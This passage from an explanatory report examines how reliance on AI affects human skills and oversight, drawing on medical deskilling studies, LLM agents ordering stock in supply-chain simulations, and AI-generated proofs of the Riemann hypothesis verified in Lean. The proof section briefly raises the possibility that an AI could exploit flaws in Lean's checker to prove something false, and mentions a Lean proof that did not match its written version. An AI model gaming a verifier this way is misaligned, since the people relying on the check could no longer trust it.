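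This is compatible with the Polish finding, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade after doctors stop using AI, as one would expect if they had changed their habits rather than lost a skill. Yuichi Mori is an author of both studies, so they don't come from rival research groups.

The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real loss. AI didn't help its experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may never have come to rely on it. Even for them, the result is statistically compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did at most 25 examinations each in the last phase. The trial also left out polyps under 5 mm, so it would not have picked up a decline in finding them.

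Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline either. For three years they followed a Japanese centre with AI in half its examination rooms, and compared 4,712 matched patients. Doctors who started with high detection rates kept them in the rooms without AI. But doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

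Together, the colonoscopy studies give some reason to expect regular users of AI to perform worse when they suddenly have to work without it, but little reason to think that experienced doctors lose the skill for good. Sánchez similarly concludes that existing research doesn't establish how much harm relying on AI does or how long it lasts.

### Learning less in the first place

The evidence on learners is stronger because researchers can randomly assign who gets AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software engineers to learn Trio, a code library for programs that handle several tasks at once. The participants were mostly junior and knew the programming language Python, but none had used Trio. Some participants had an AI assistant for two coding tasks and the others did not. They all then took a quiz.

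Those who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had coded by hand, according to Anthropic, the AI company behind the study. The AI users finished coding about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be chance. The largest gap in quiz scores was on debugging, which means finding out why code doesn't work. PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity* reports that people without AI ran into three times as many errors while coding. The errors probably slowed them down, but fixing them also gave them practice at debugging.

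People who supervise AI-written software need to recognise faults and understand their causes, but this is the part of the work that the AI users learned least about.

How people used the AI seemed to matter too. Participants who asked it about concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%, according to InfoQ (2026). But participants chose their own approach, and the more curious ones might have learned more anyway. Some of the groups were also tiny. The group with the best scores, averaging 86%, had only two people, according to Engineer's Codex. They had the AI write code and then questioned it until they understood the result.

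Engineer's Codex also objects that the quiz left out writing code, the task on which AI helps most, and that the coding session lasted only about 35 minutes. The objection about the quiz is weaker if the aim is to find out whether people can check an AI's work. The short session is a limitation because the experiment measured what people learned in one sitting, and they might have caught up after a month of using Trio at work.

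*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect on much simpler work, from a larger set of experiments with 1,222 participants in all. In one experiment, everyone solved 12 fraction problems, and some people had the AI model GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Those who had used the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

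That comparison had a flaw. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone who was bad at fractions could pass that test by copying from the AI. When they repeated the experiment with an unaided test at the start, the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. AI still lowered performance in this better experiment, but by about a third as much as in the original.

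Here too, the harm was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while people who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as those who had no AI.

The AI users had missed some practice, and they may also have got used to instant answers and become less willing to make an effort. They would not have forgotten how to multiply fractions in fifteen minutes. Their pay didn't depend on getting the problems right, so they had little reason to persist. The experiments measured performance only minutes after participants lost access to the AI, and the effect might be gone by the next day or grow with daily use.

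Bastani and colleagues tested learning over a longer period in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). High-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 scored 17% lower on a later exam without it than students who had practised alone. The harm was much smaller among students who used a version designed to act as a tutor, which Liu and colleagues describe as having "partially mitigated" it. AI help therefore doesn't have to prevent learning, but it matters whether students still have to work out the answer.

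Park and colleagues estimated how quickly people forget skills when they delegate to AI, based on Bastani's finding that students' exam scores were 17% lower. But those students were compared with other students, not with their own earlier scores, so the result shows that they learned less, not that they forgot anything. A model that treats skill that never formed as lost skill may badly misjudge how fast experienced workers would decline.

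### When an organisation drops its software

To learn whether a whole organisation could manage without its software, researchers have to observe one trying, because tests of individuals can't show this. *The Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2018) is a case study of a company that gave up a system that had automated some of its office work. The company found that it no longer had the know-how to do that work without the system.

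*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that human abilities don't necessarily return by themselves once a system is withdrawn, contrary to a common assumption. An organisation may be short of skilled staff, and those who remain may lack confidence in their own decisions. It may also have lost tacit knowledge, which people pick up on the job and never write down, such as which supplier's delivery dates are too optimistic. Refresher training can help employees who are out of practice, but it can't bring back what former employees knew.

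This case involves a single company, and its software was older than today's AI. It shows that such a loss can happen and that a company may notice it only after giving up the system. We can't tell from it how often this happens or how long most organisations would take to recover.

Organisations seldom publish what they learn when they drop an AI system. Between 2014 and 2017, Amazon developed a tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars, and later abandoned it because it was biased against women. Journalists covered the bias in detail, but Frimpong found no independently verified account of whether using the tool had changed how recruiters judged applicants.

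### Handing over judgement in everyday conversations

People can also keep their skills and still let AI make decisions they would have wanted to make themselves. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They used AI to rate how far each conversation might leave users with false beliefs, or let Claude make moral judgements or personal decisions for them. One group of users, for example, kept asking what to write to a romantic partner and seemed to send Claude's answers word for word.

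Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations a day.

The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Users also rated these riskier conversations positively more often than usual. A company that trains its AI to please users in the short term may therefore encourage them to hand over more to the AI.

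These figures mostly describe a risk of harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values in only 0.018% of conversations, such as regret over sending a message the AI had drafted. They think the true figure is higher, because people who regret following advice often don't come back to say so. The ratings are also approximate. The AI's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but there were only four levels, so it could have confused moderate cases with severe ones.

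Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, or to judge and act by their own values. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars loses no power in this sense if satellite navigation still gets them where they want to go. This distinction is close to the one between doing a job and choosing its goals.

However, the study has little bearing on AI-run systems. It covered consumer chats and filtered out purely technical ones. A buyer who approves a thousand software-generated orders without reading them would not appear in it. The study also could not show whether the same person was handing more over to AI each month, because it examined each conversation separately.

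### The studies nobody has done

Few studies follow the same people for long enough to see a slow decline. Experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial took about ten months on average to go from the first phase to the last, and the learning experiments with engineers and on fractions each took a single session. Pilots have used automation for much longer, but researchers have mostly compared different pilots. Gan and Gan propose combining records of how much unaided work people do with repeated tests of their skill. That would show whether people who practise less lose skill faster, and how long they take to recover it.

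Tests of whole organisations are even rarer, and none of these studies switched off the AI across a working warehouse, hospital or utility to measure how much of the service its staff could keep running. Such a test could reveal problems that have little to do with individual skill. A retailer might have five excellent buyers but need fifty, or find that its only current list of suppliers is inside the software it has switched off.

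## How far does AI run logistics, and how does it fail there?

In logistics, at least, we can name the jobs people would have to take back in such a test, because one large company has described in some detail what it gives to AI.

### A shipment at C.H. Robinson

A freight broker finds trucks, ships and planes for companies with goods to move. C.H. Robinson, an American broker that owns very little transport equipment, arranged about 37 million shipments for 75,000 customers in 2025, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with the US securities regulator. It handles much of this work with AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to carry out tasks.

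C.H. Robinson sets out the steps in slides from May 2026. When a customer emails to ask what it would cost to move a load, an agent reads the email, gets a price from the company's pricing software and replies within 32 seconds. If the customer emails an order, another agent enters it into the system in 90 seconds. Software then chooses the best time for a pickup or delivery and requests it, which takes about a minute. Other agents assign a carrier, track the load, deal with the documents and settle the bill. The company advertises these times to customers and doesn't explain in the slides whether they are averages.

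AI runs the system for routine loads, while people set the pricing strategy for each customer, configure the software for each location, give feedback on its quotes and handle exceptions. For example, if nobody has confirmed that a carrier collected a load, an AI agent asks the carrier. If the carrier collected it, the agent records the pickup time. If the goods weren't ready, the software works out what should happen next and brings in a person.

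A missed pickup is easy to catch because the confirmation is missing. If the pricing software quoted slightly too little on thousands of loads, each shipment would look normal, and someone would have to study the totals to find the mistake.

C.H. Robinson is still handing more work to AI, and in October 2026 it announced agents for ocean freight, air freight and customs clearance (*C.H. Robinson führt Lean AI für Seefracht, Luftfracht und Zollabfertigung ein*, 2026). International quotes that used to take days now take minutes, according to STAT Times' *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to reduce global freight delays* (2026).

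### How many people would it take to go back?

C.H. Robinson says that shipments per person per day in its two main divisions have risen by more than 60% since the end of 2022. The figure is from a company statement that Ohlemeier (2026) republished as *C.H. Robinson Extends Multi-Year Outperformance in Q2 2026*. The company partly credits "Lean" management, a method of cutting waste that doesn't need AI. It also says that its strategy is "not about automating tasks or taking people out of the process", though its annual report describes technology that automates steps from the price quote to the delivery appointment.

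C.H. Robinson had 11,855 employees at the end of 2025. It sold its European trucking business in February 2025, so comparing that number with earlier years wouldn't show how many jobs AI had replaced.

If each person now handles 1.6 times as many shipments as in 2022, returning to that year's methods would take 1.6 times as many people for the same volume. About 9,900 employees work in the company's network of offices rather than in support functions, so the company would need roughly 6,000 more. That estimate is probably too high, since some of the improvement came from better management and would remain without AI. But even half that number would take a long time to hire and train.

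C.H. Robinson still has people who know the work. In 2025, 79% of its managers had been there for more than five years, so they had joined well before ChatGPT was released. As with Bainbridge's automated plants, the company might cope better without its AI agents today than in ten years, when more of those managers will have left.

### Warehouses, ports and stock orders

In a November 2026 survey by MIT and Mecalux, a company that sells warehouse equipment and software, 57% of organisations expected AI to make more than a quarter of warehouse decisions by 2028. This is only an expectation, and such plans can meet resistance, as Amazon's staffing tool did. The share of decisions AI makes is also a poor measure of its control, because it counts closing the warehouse the same as choosing which shelf a worker should visit next, a choice that might be made thousands of times a day.

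At some container ports, software directs driverless vehicles and automated cranes, but much of it follows fixed rules that engineers wrote. A port can depend on software that contains no AI, as the shipping company Maersk found when a cyberattack halted work at some of its terminals in 2017.

For years, retailers such as Amazon have used forecasting software to order stock. A newer idea is to have AI agents place the orders at every company along a supply chain, from the shop back to the factory. Researchers have tested this mainly in simulations, most of which are versions of a classroom exercise from the 1960s.

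### The Beer Game

In the Beer Game, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the first three decide how much beer to order from the next company up the chain, and the factory decides how much to brew. Players pay for the stock they hold and a penalty for orders they can't fill. They can't talk to one another, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and a shipment usually takes two weeks to arrive. They aim to keep the chain's total cost as low as possible.

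Most groups produce a bullwhip effect, in which small swings in customer demand grow into large swings in orders further up the chain. This can happen even when everyone behaves sensibly. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are no delays, and that each company wants to hold two weeks' stock and assumes this week's orders will continue. Customers have been buying 4 cases a week, so every company holds 8. One week, customers buy 5.

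The retailer orders 5 cases to replace what it sold and 2 more to raise its stock from 8 to 10, which makes 7. The wholesaler sees its orders jump from 4 to 7. It orders 7 to replace those and 6 more to raise its own stock from 8 to 14, which makes 13. By the same reasoning, the distributor orders 31 and the factory brews 85. One extra case sold by the retailer has led the factory to brew 81 extra cases. The next week, the retailer goes back to ordering 5, and the companies above it have so much stock that they order almost nothing.

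Delays make this worse because players easily forget beer they have ordered but not yet received. When they run short of stock, they order it again, and then everything arrives together.

### Good averages and bad runs

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four positions to AI agents and compared them with more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions. The best AI set-up had costs up to 80% lower than the student teams. It used a small model, Qwen-3 4B, with carefully worded instructions, a spending limit and a central program that told every agent what customers were buying. Without that help, the same model's costs were still 77% lower. Earlier studies found that experienced managers get results similar to those of students in this game.

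The researchers also ran the same 25-week game 30 times for each model, with identical customer demand each time. The spread in the table is the standard deviation as a share of the average. The standard deviation measures how far runs typically were from the average. The figures for the spending limit are calculated from the percentage savings that Long and colleagues report.

| AI running the chain | Average cost | Worst of 30 runs | Spread |
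|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending limit | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B with further training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The reported savings imply that the student teams' average cost was between about 5,900 and 6,900. GPT-5 mini's average cost was a third lower, but its worst run cost more than the student average. Qwen-3 4B's worst run cost less than half the student average.

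The retailer's orders hardly differed between runs. The differences were larger at the wholesaler and largest at the distributor and the factory, and they grew from week to week. If the wholesaler orders slightly more in one run than in another, it has more stock a few weeks later, which changes its next order and then the distributor's. Long and colleagues call this "agent bullwhip". It appeared even when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, so it came from the AI's decisions and not from changes in demand.

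Long and colleagues tried to make the runs more alike by asking the model for each order 10 or 100 times and using the most common answer, but neither number worked. They think the model had no stable ordering policy to begin with. It overreacted to shortages and failed to account for stock already on its way, and asking it a hundred times tended to repeat the same mistakes.

### Training the agents or limiting them

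Further training worked much better. The model played batches of simulated games, and training reinforced the decisions that led to lower costs than others in the same batch. Average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and the worst run after training cost less than the average run before it.

But this worked only when a single model learned from all four positions in the chain. When Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each company on that company's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. Real supply chains consist of separate companies that may not want to disclose their costs to suppliers and customers. If they all used the same trained model, they would also risk a common-mode failure, in which many systems fail at once because they share a component.

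In a simpler approach, Long and colleagues capped the agents' spending at twice total customer demand, so that an agent that ran out of stock couldn't respond with an enormous order. For the untrained Qwen-3 4B, the cap cut the average cost by 22% and the worst cost by 45%. In a separate test of a budget limit, the same model's average cost fell by only 3%, so the benefit may depend heavily on how the limit works.

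A limit like this gives people some effective control without requiring them to plan every order, but someone still has to choose the number. If the limit is too high, it stops very little, and if it is too low, the agents can't respond when customers want more. In the game, the researchers knew total demand in advance. A real company would need someone with a good idea of what a normal order looks like, which people learn by placing orders.

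### The same game, played twice

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested three small AI models in a different four-company chain, adapted from a classroom game about running a factory. In some games, a fire stopped the supplier's production for three of the 12 periods. With AI in charge, the variance of the retailer's orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, and the variance of the supplier's orders was 13 to 179 times that of customer demand.

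Variance is based on squared differences, so these ratios look larger than the swings themselves. A ratio of 25 means orders typically swung 5 times as much as demand, and 179 means about 13 times as much. A textbook ordering formula also amplified demand, with ratios of about 6 at the retailer and 41 at the supplier in games without a fire. One of the AI models did worse than the formula at every company, but the others sometimes did better. A much simpler rule, under which each company ordered exactly what its customer had ordered, caused almost no amplification except at the supplier during the fire.

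Much of the AI's amplification came from ordering in bursts. Two of the models ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions and then placed a large order, even though the game had no delivery charge to make this worthwhile. The bursts barely affected customers, because the retailer filled at least 94% of their orders in every game. A manager who watched only customer service would have thought the chain was running well.

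Amar then repeated some games with the same model, instructions and customer demand. In one, the supplier's ratio was 8 the first time and 134 the second. With that model, the fire appeared to make almost no difference to the factory's orders in the first set of games, but to multiply the ratio by about six in the second.

In the first round, 22 of one model's 288 calls failed, mostly because the model's output hit a length limit before it gave an answer. The game recorded each failure as an order for zero units. Amar now counts failed calls separately. A real company could make the same mistake, since an order the software never placed looks much like a decision to order nothing.

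In this pilot, Amar tested three small models on three patterns of customer demand, with 12 periods per game, and repeated the games for only two of the models. The exact ratios could easily change in a larger test. The huge differences between identical games are better established, because a few such differences are enough to show that one run is a poor guide to the next.

People can be just as erratic. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents in the Beer Game with people in two earlier experiments. The median variance of orders was only somewhat lower for the AI (12 to 23) than for people (20 to 31). The mean variance was 29 to 58 for the AI, but 1,148 in one human experiment and 8,434 in the other. A small number of extreme results must have raised the human means that much. Replacing the AI with people would therefore not prevent rare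 disasters, and might cause more of them.

### A typhoon that may not come

Those tests mostly used small models, and none gave the agents advance warning of trouble. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) tested four newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its supply chain has a retailer, a wholesaler, an importer and an overseas factory, with a port between the factory and the importer.

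On day 11, all four companies learn of a 50% chance that a typhoon will close the port. On day 15, an update raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30%. If the port closes, it stays shut from day 17 to day 19 and then takes until about day 31 to clear the backlog. An order takes four days to arrive, so only orders the importer places on days 11 and 12 can arrive before the port closes.

Preparing for the closure gains little. The port would normally handle about 4 units a day for this chain, so a three-day closure delays 12 units, and a 50% chance of closure gives an expected shortage of 6. Of the simple rules Joo and colleagues tried, the best had the importer add half the expected shortage, or 3 units, to its target stock while everyone else carried on as usual. This lowered the chain's cost by about 1% across 1,000 simulated demand patterns.

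When the update showed the typhoon heading for the port, a chain whose importer prepared for the full expected shortage ordered 14 extra units in total. The chain run by GPT-6.1 Terra ordered about the same, but the chains run by the other three models ordered far more, with 26 extra units for GPT-6.2 Sol, 33 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 47 for Claude Opus 5.5. In those three chains, even the retailer and the wholesaler stocked up, although neither got its goods directly through the port.

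On average, the warning raised the cost of every AI-run chain. The increase was clear for Opus and Sonnet, which did worse with the warning under all 10 patterns of demand. For Terra and Sol, it was small enough to be chance. Sonnet's cost rose most, by 169 units per run, or about 16% of its cost in normal weather. By the time the typhoon came, Sonnet's wholesaler had ordered so much that it drained the importer's stock just when the importer couldn't get more. The importer then ordered more than usual while the port was shut, but those goods had to wait in the queue.

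In normal weather, none of the four models produced a bullwhip effect. On average, orders at every company in their chains swung less than customer demand did. This suggests that AI doesn't have to amplify swings in demand, though the agents in this study knew the range of demand in advance. A company could therefore have run any of these chains through months of ordinary weather without learning how it would react to a typhoon warning.

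Joo and colleagues tested only one typhoon and one set of instructions, and had the models do little reasoning before each order. They also didn't give the same warnings to people, who can also panic-buy. So the study shows that these agents did worse than a simple formula, but not whether human planners would have done better.

### What the planner sees

Suppose a planner is responsible for a supply chain that AI runs well in 29 seasons out of 30. If the seasons are independent, there is a 71% chance that the first ten all go well. If they do, the average results will look excellent, and the planner will have had little reason to practise running the chain without AI. The company may also have let the other planners go.

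A bad season may be hard to recognise. In Long and colleagues' experiments, the retailer's orders looked much the same in good and bad runs, while the trouble built up at the distributor and the factory. In a real supply chain, those would probably be other companies, whose orders the retailer's planner can't see and has no authority to change.

A company can look for bad runs in advance by running its agents through the same simulated season many times, as Long and colleagues did. This is cheap; Amar's whole pilot cost less than a dollar in AI fees. But it finds only problems that arise in the situations somebody thought to simulate. A test without a typhoon warning would have missed the fault in Sonnet's chain.

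If the planner notices the problem and switches the agents off, the goods the agents have already ordered will keep arriving. The planner has to work out how much is on its way and order correspondingly less, which is what people in the Beer Game find hardest. In the classic experiment that Joo and colleagues use for comparison, players took account of only about a third of the stock they had ordered but not received. Three of the four AI models in the typhoon study took account of more. A planner who had placed orders every week for years might have learned to do better, but one who had spent those years watching good averages would be taking over as a beginner, with orders and stock already swinging up and down.

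## Can scientists still direct research that AI carries out?

Scientists may find it harder than supply chain planners to notice that they no longer understand the work AI does for them, because AI can give them a correct result that none of them can explain. A planner who no longer understands a supply chain can at least see when the shelves are empty.

Running a supply chain involves doing the work, judging it and choosing its goals. Research involves the same three tasks, but researchers also try to understand the result, which means knowing why it holds and what else it might lead to. A mathematician can choose a problem, leave the proof to AI, have a computer check it and still be unable to explain the proof to a student. This happened in November 2026 with the most famous open problem in mathematics.

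### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how many prime numbers there are up to a given size. Near a large number n, about one number in ln(n) is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these chances gives an estimate of the number of primes up to n. If the hypothesis is true, the error in that estimate is never much larger than the square root of n, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). For the roughly 38 billion primes below a trillion, the error would be no more than about a million.

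Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had planned since his student days to work on a particular problem, and had tried to learn every tool it might need. In the autumn of 2026 he worked on it with Claude, Anthropic's AI, and he released a proof on 20 November. He had ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then did more and more of the mathematics, and Alpöge wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admitted that he had little mastery of some of the mathematics in the final argument.

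*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released only computer code because the written versions of the claimed proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. The code was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length.

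Alpöge chose the question and shaped the approach, while Claude did much of the work. No one, including Alpöge, had to follow the whole argument to find out whether it was right.

### How a computer can be sure

A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so small that each one follows from the basic rules of logic and mathematics. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Hales explains that people generally leave the checking to a computer because there are so many steps. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any breaks a rule. Just as a chess arbiter can confirm that every move in a game was legal without being able to explain why White won, the kernel can confirm that a proof is valid without explaining why it works.

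But the kernel confirms only that the code proves the statement written in it, so people still have to read that statement. If someone had changed a definition so that the "Riemann hypothesis" became trivial, the kernel would still have accepted a valid proof of the wrong statement. Experts had already vetted a version of the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that version. Dozens of people compiled the code, several separately written checkers accepted the proof, and the communities certified it as correct the day after its release.

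The mathematician Michael Rubinstein describes his own checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). The results depend on 1,484,729 definitions, theorems and other declarations in the code. Even at one a minute, reading them all would take about 3,100 working days.

A checker can also have faults. On the day of the release, Aaronson warned that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit flaws in Lean to prove something false, though he saw no sign that this had happened. Earlier in 2026, powerful AI models had helped people find a series of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers, as the Lean developer Joachim Breitner recounts in *Riemann con leche* (2026). In response, Breitner created a checker with a proof, based on standard set theory, that it can't accept a false theorem. It was ready just in time for volunteers to use it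 and a second checker of the same kind on the Riemann proof.

This is an unusually good way to supervise work that people can't follow. People read a short statement, and independent programs that anyone can rerun check the rest. Checking an ordinary proof is much less reliable. Also on 20 November, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had already spent months on the draft, but readers using AI models alerted Vakil to problems within about eight hours, as Torres recounts.

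### What the checker leaves out

Mathematicians still can't tell from the check why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Rubinstein is writing a guide to the proof with help from three AI systems. The second draft is 265 pages long and covers only the original hypothesis, although Alpöge's code proves a more general one. The draft still relies on 13 intermediate claims that it doesn't prove outright. Aaronson expects mathematicians will probably need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

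They already understand another AI proof from the same month. In 2009, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked how much less data a quantum computer needs to read than an ordinary one to answer a yes-or-no question about random data. They showed that the saving can't be dramatic if a certain claim about polynomials is true. Roughly, the claim is that when a simple enough formula depends on many bits of data, at least one of those bits noticeably affects the result. An ordinary computer can read that bit, then the next influential one, and so on until the remaining bits hardly matter.

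David Turturean proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture using a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence and a non-public Anthropic model. The proof has been checked in Lean, and experts have also read and understood it, as Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). Four researchers at MIT and Stanford wrote an explanation, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), which organises the argument around four main steps and relates each to earlier research. They presented a weaker version of the result to make the key ideas clearer. To do that, they had to know which parts of the proof were essential and which they could give up, and they couldn't have learned this from a computer check.

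Blanc and colleagues used Anthropic's public models in their work, so AI can help people understand a proof as well as find one. Aaronson had not yet understood this proof when he wrote about it, and he says he is no longer an expert on his own conjecture. Mathematicians can still build on the proof as long as some of them understand it.

AI produces proofs much faster than people can study them. In October, OpenAI released more than 370 results in one day, and people appeared to have understood almost none of them (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026).

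Such a backlog may slow later research. On 3 September, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) gave the example of whether the Navier-Stokes equations for fluids can break down. The answer would do little for weather forecasting, because engineers and meteorologists already know well what their simulations can and can't do. Tao had hoped that AI would help people both solve the problem and lay the groundwork for further advances. He warned that a solution written mainly by AI might instead spoil the problem as a source of those advances. Five days later, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution (De Toffoli and Duede, *After Math*, 2026).

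In November, Tao ranked three newer AI-assisted results by how well mathematicians had "digested" them. The Riemann proof came last, although Tao noted in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that mathematicians could at least ask its human author for help.

Understanding also affects who can direct the next project. Alpöge could steer Claude because he had spent years learning number theory. Later mathematicians, like the operators of Bainbridge's automated plants, may not have that background if they mostly collect finished proofs. But they may not need it. Torres cites a Quanta report that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. In that case, people still choose the question but no longer have much say in how to answer it.

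### More ideas than experiments

Most sciences have no equivalent of Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs against formal rules. To find out whether a protein does what AI predicts, for example, someone has to make the protein and test it.

Researchers from Google, Google DeepMind, MIT and other universities surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK for *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026). Those who reported that AI saved them time saved nearly seven hours a week on average, which they mostly put back into research. The average excludes everyone else, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). About 41% of respondents said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Because the survey recruited people through online panels, it may include too many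 frequent users of AI, as Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

Suppose a laboratory has ten promising ideas a month and can test five, so its backlog grows by five a month. If AI doubles the number of ideas but not the number of experiments, the backlog grows by 15 a month. The laboratory will make more discoveries only if it picks better ideas to test than before. About 44% of the surveyed scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years.

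Codreanu told Hall that 46% of scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. In laboratory science, checking the output often means running the experiment, so better AI can't remove the need for it, though it might reduce the number of wasted tests.

### Who decides what to test?

A laboratory with 20 ideas and room to test five has to turn down the other 15. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), an interview published by Gamble, Codreanu suggests that AI could help by scoring ideas on feasibility, novelty and expected value.

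When software ranks research ideas, the result depends heavily on how it weighs an idea's chance of success against its value. Suppose one idea has an 80% chance of working and would be worth 1 point to the field if it did, while another has a 5% chance and would be worth 40. The safe idea ranks first by chance of success, but the risky one ranks first by expected value, at 2 points against 0.8. Whoever sets the scoring rule therefore largely decides what the laboratory studies.

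As with Amazon's stock orders, the laboratory can't tell whether the software chooses well unless it also tests a few ideas that the software ranked low or that scientists picked without it.

For now, scientists seem to share the choice of research question with AI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked the AI what to investigate when exploring a new direction, but when developing a specific question, they typically supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. They followed up on the AI's answers about a third of the time, for example to ask for a check or revision, and may have checked some of the other answers without telling ChatGPT. All three researchers work for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and people who enrol in its plan for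 academics may use AI differently from other scientists.

Automated laboratories, which plan and run their own experiments, could take over more of this process, but they are still at an early stage. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual ones, told Hall that real ones can handle only a fairly limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Animal experiments are much harder to automate, and existing automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

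In most experimental science, people have effective control because an AI's suggestion can't be tested until someone commits money and laboratory time to it. They have less control in fields that work entirely on computers, where an AI can propose an idea, test it in a simulation and use the result to choose the next idea. The main limits on the AI there are the cost of computing and the quality of the data.

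### Believing that you understand

The proof has 17 million lines of code, so it is obvious that nobody has read it. A short, fluent explanation from AI may be more misleading. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in 2024 that AI can give scientists an illusion of understanding, so they produce more while understanding less.

"Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research" (2024) describes several ways scientists who use AI can overestimate what they understand. They may think they understand a phenomenon deeply because AI predicts it well. They may believe they are considering every plausible hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI tools can test. They may also treat AI as having no point of view, although its training data and designers give it one. If many scientists use the same few tools, they may all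 overlook the same things, and no colleague will be working differently enough to notice.

Something similar can happen even in mathematics. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result did not match the written proof. A reader of the written proof might think they had understood the argument the computer checked, when they had read a different one.

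Codreanu and colleagues' survey of scientists fits Messeri and Crockett's worry but doesn't prove it. Most respondents reported greater ambition and broader research agendas, yet about half said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. AI may do both, by showing people ideas from other fields while making routine projects easier to finish. Or research may feel broader than it is. The survey can't distinguish these possibilities because it relies on scientists' impressions.

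### Is research getting narrower?

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers used AI. Scientists who used AI published more and were cited more, but science as a whole concentrated on a narrower range of topics. James Evans, one of the researchers, thinks AI tools are "completing" fields much faster than they are opening new ones, according to sciencenews.dk's *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*.

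The study's definition of AI includes statistical machine learning from as early as the 1980s, so its findings may not apply to today's chatbots and agents. Its method of identifying AI research also made errors, scoring 0.875 out of 1 on a standard test of accuracy. AI may not have caused the narrowing, since it may have spread fastest in fields that were already attracting more people.

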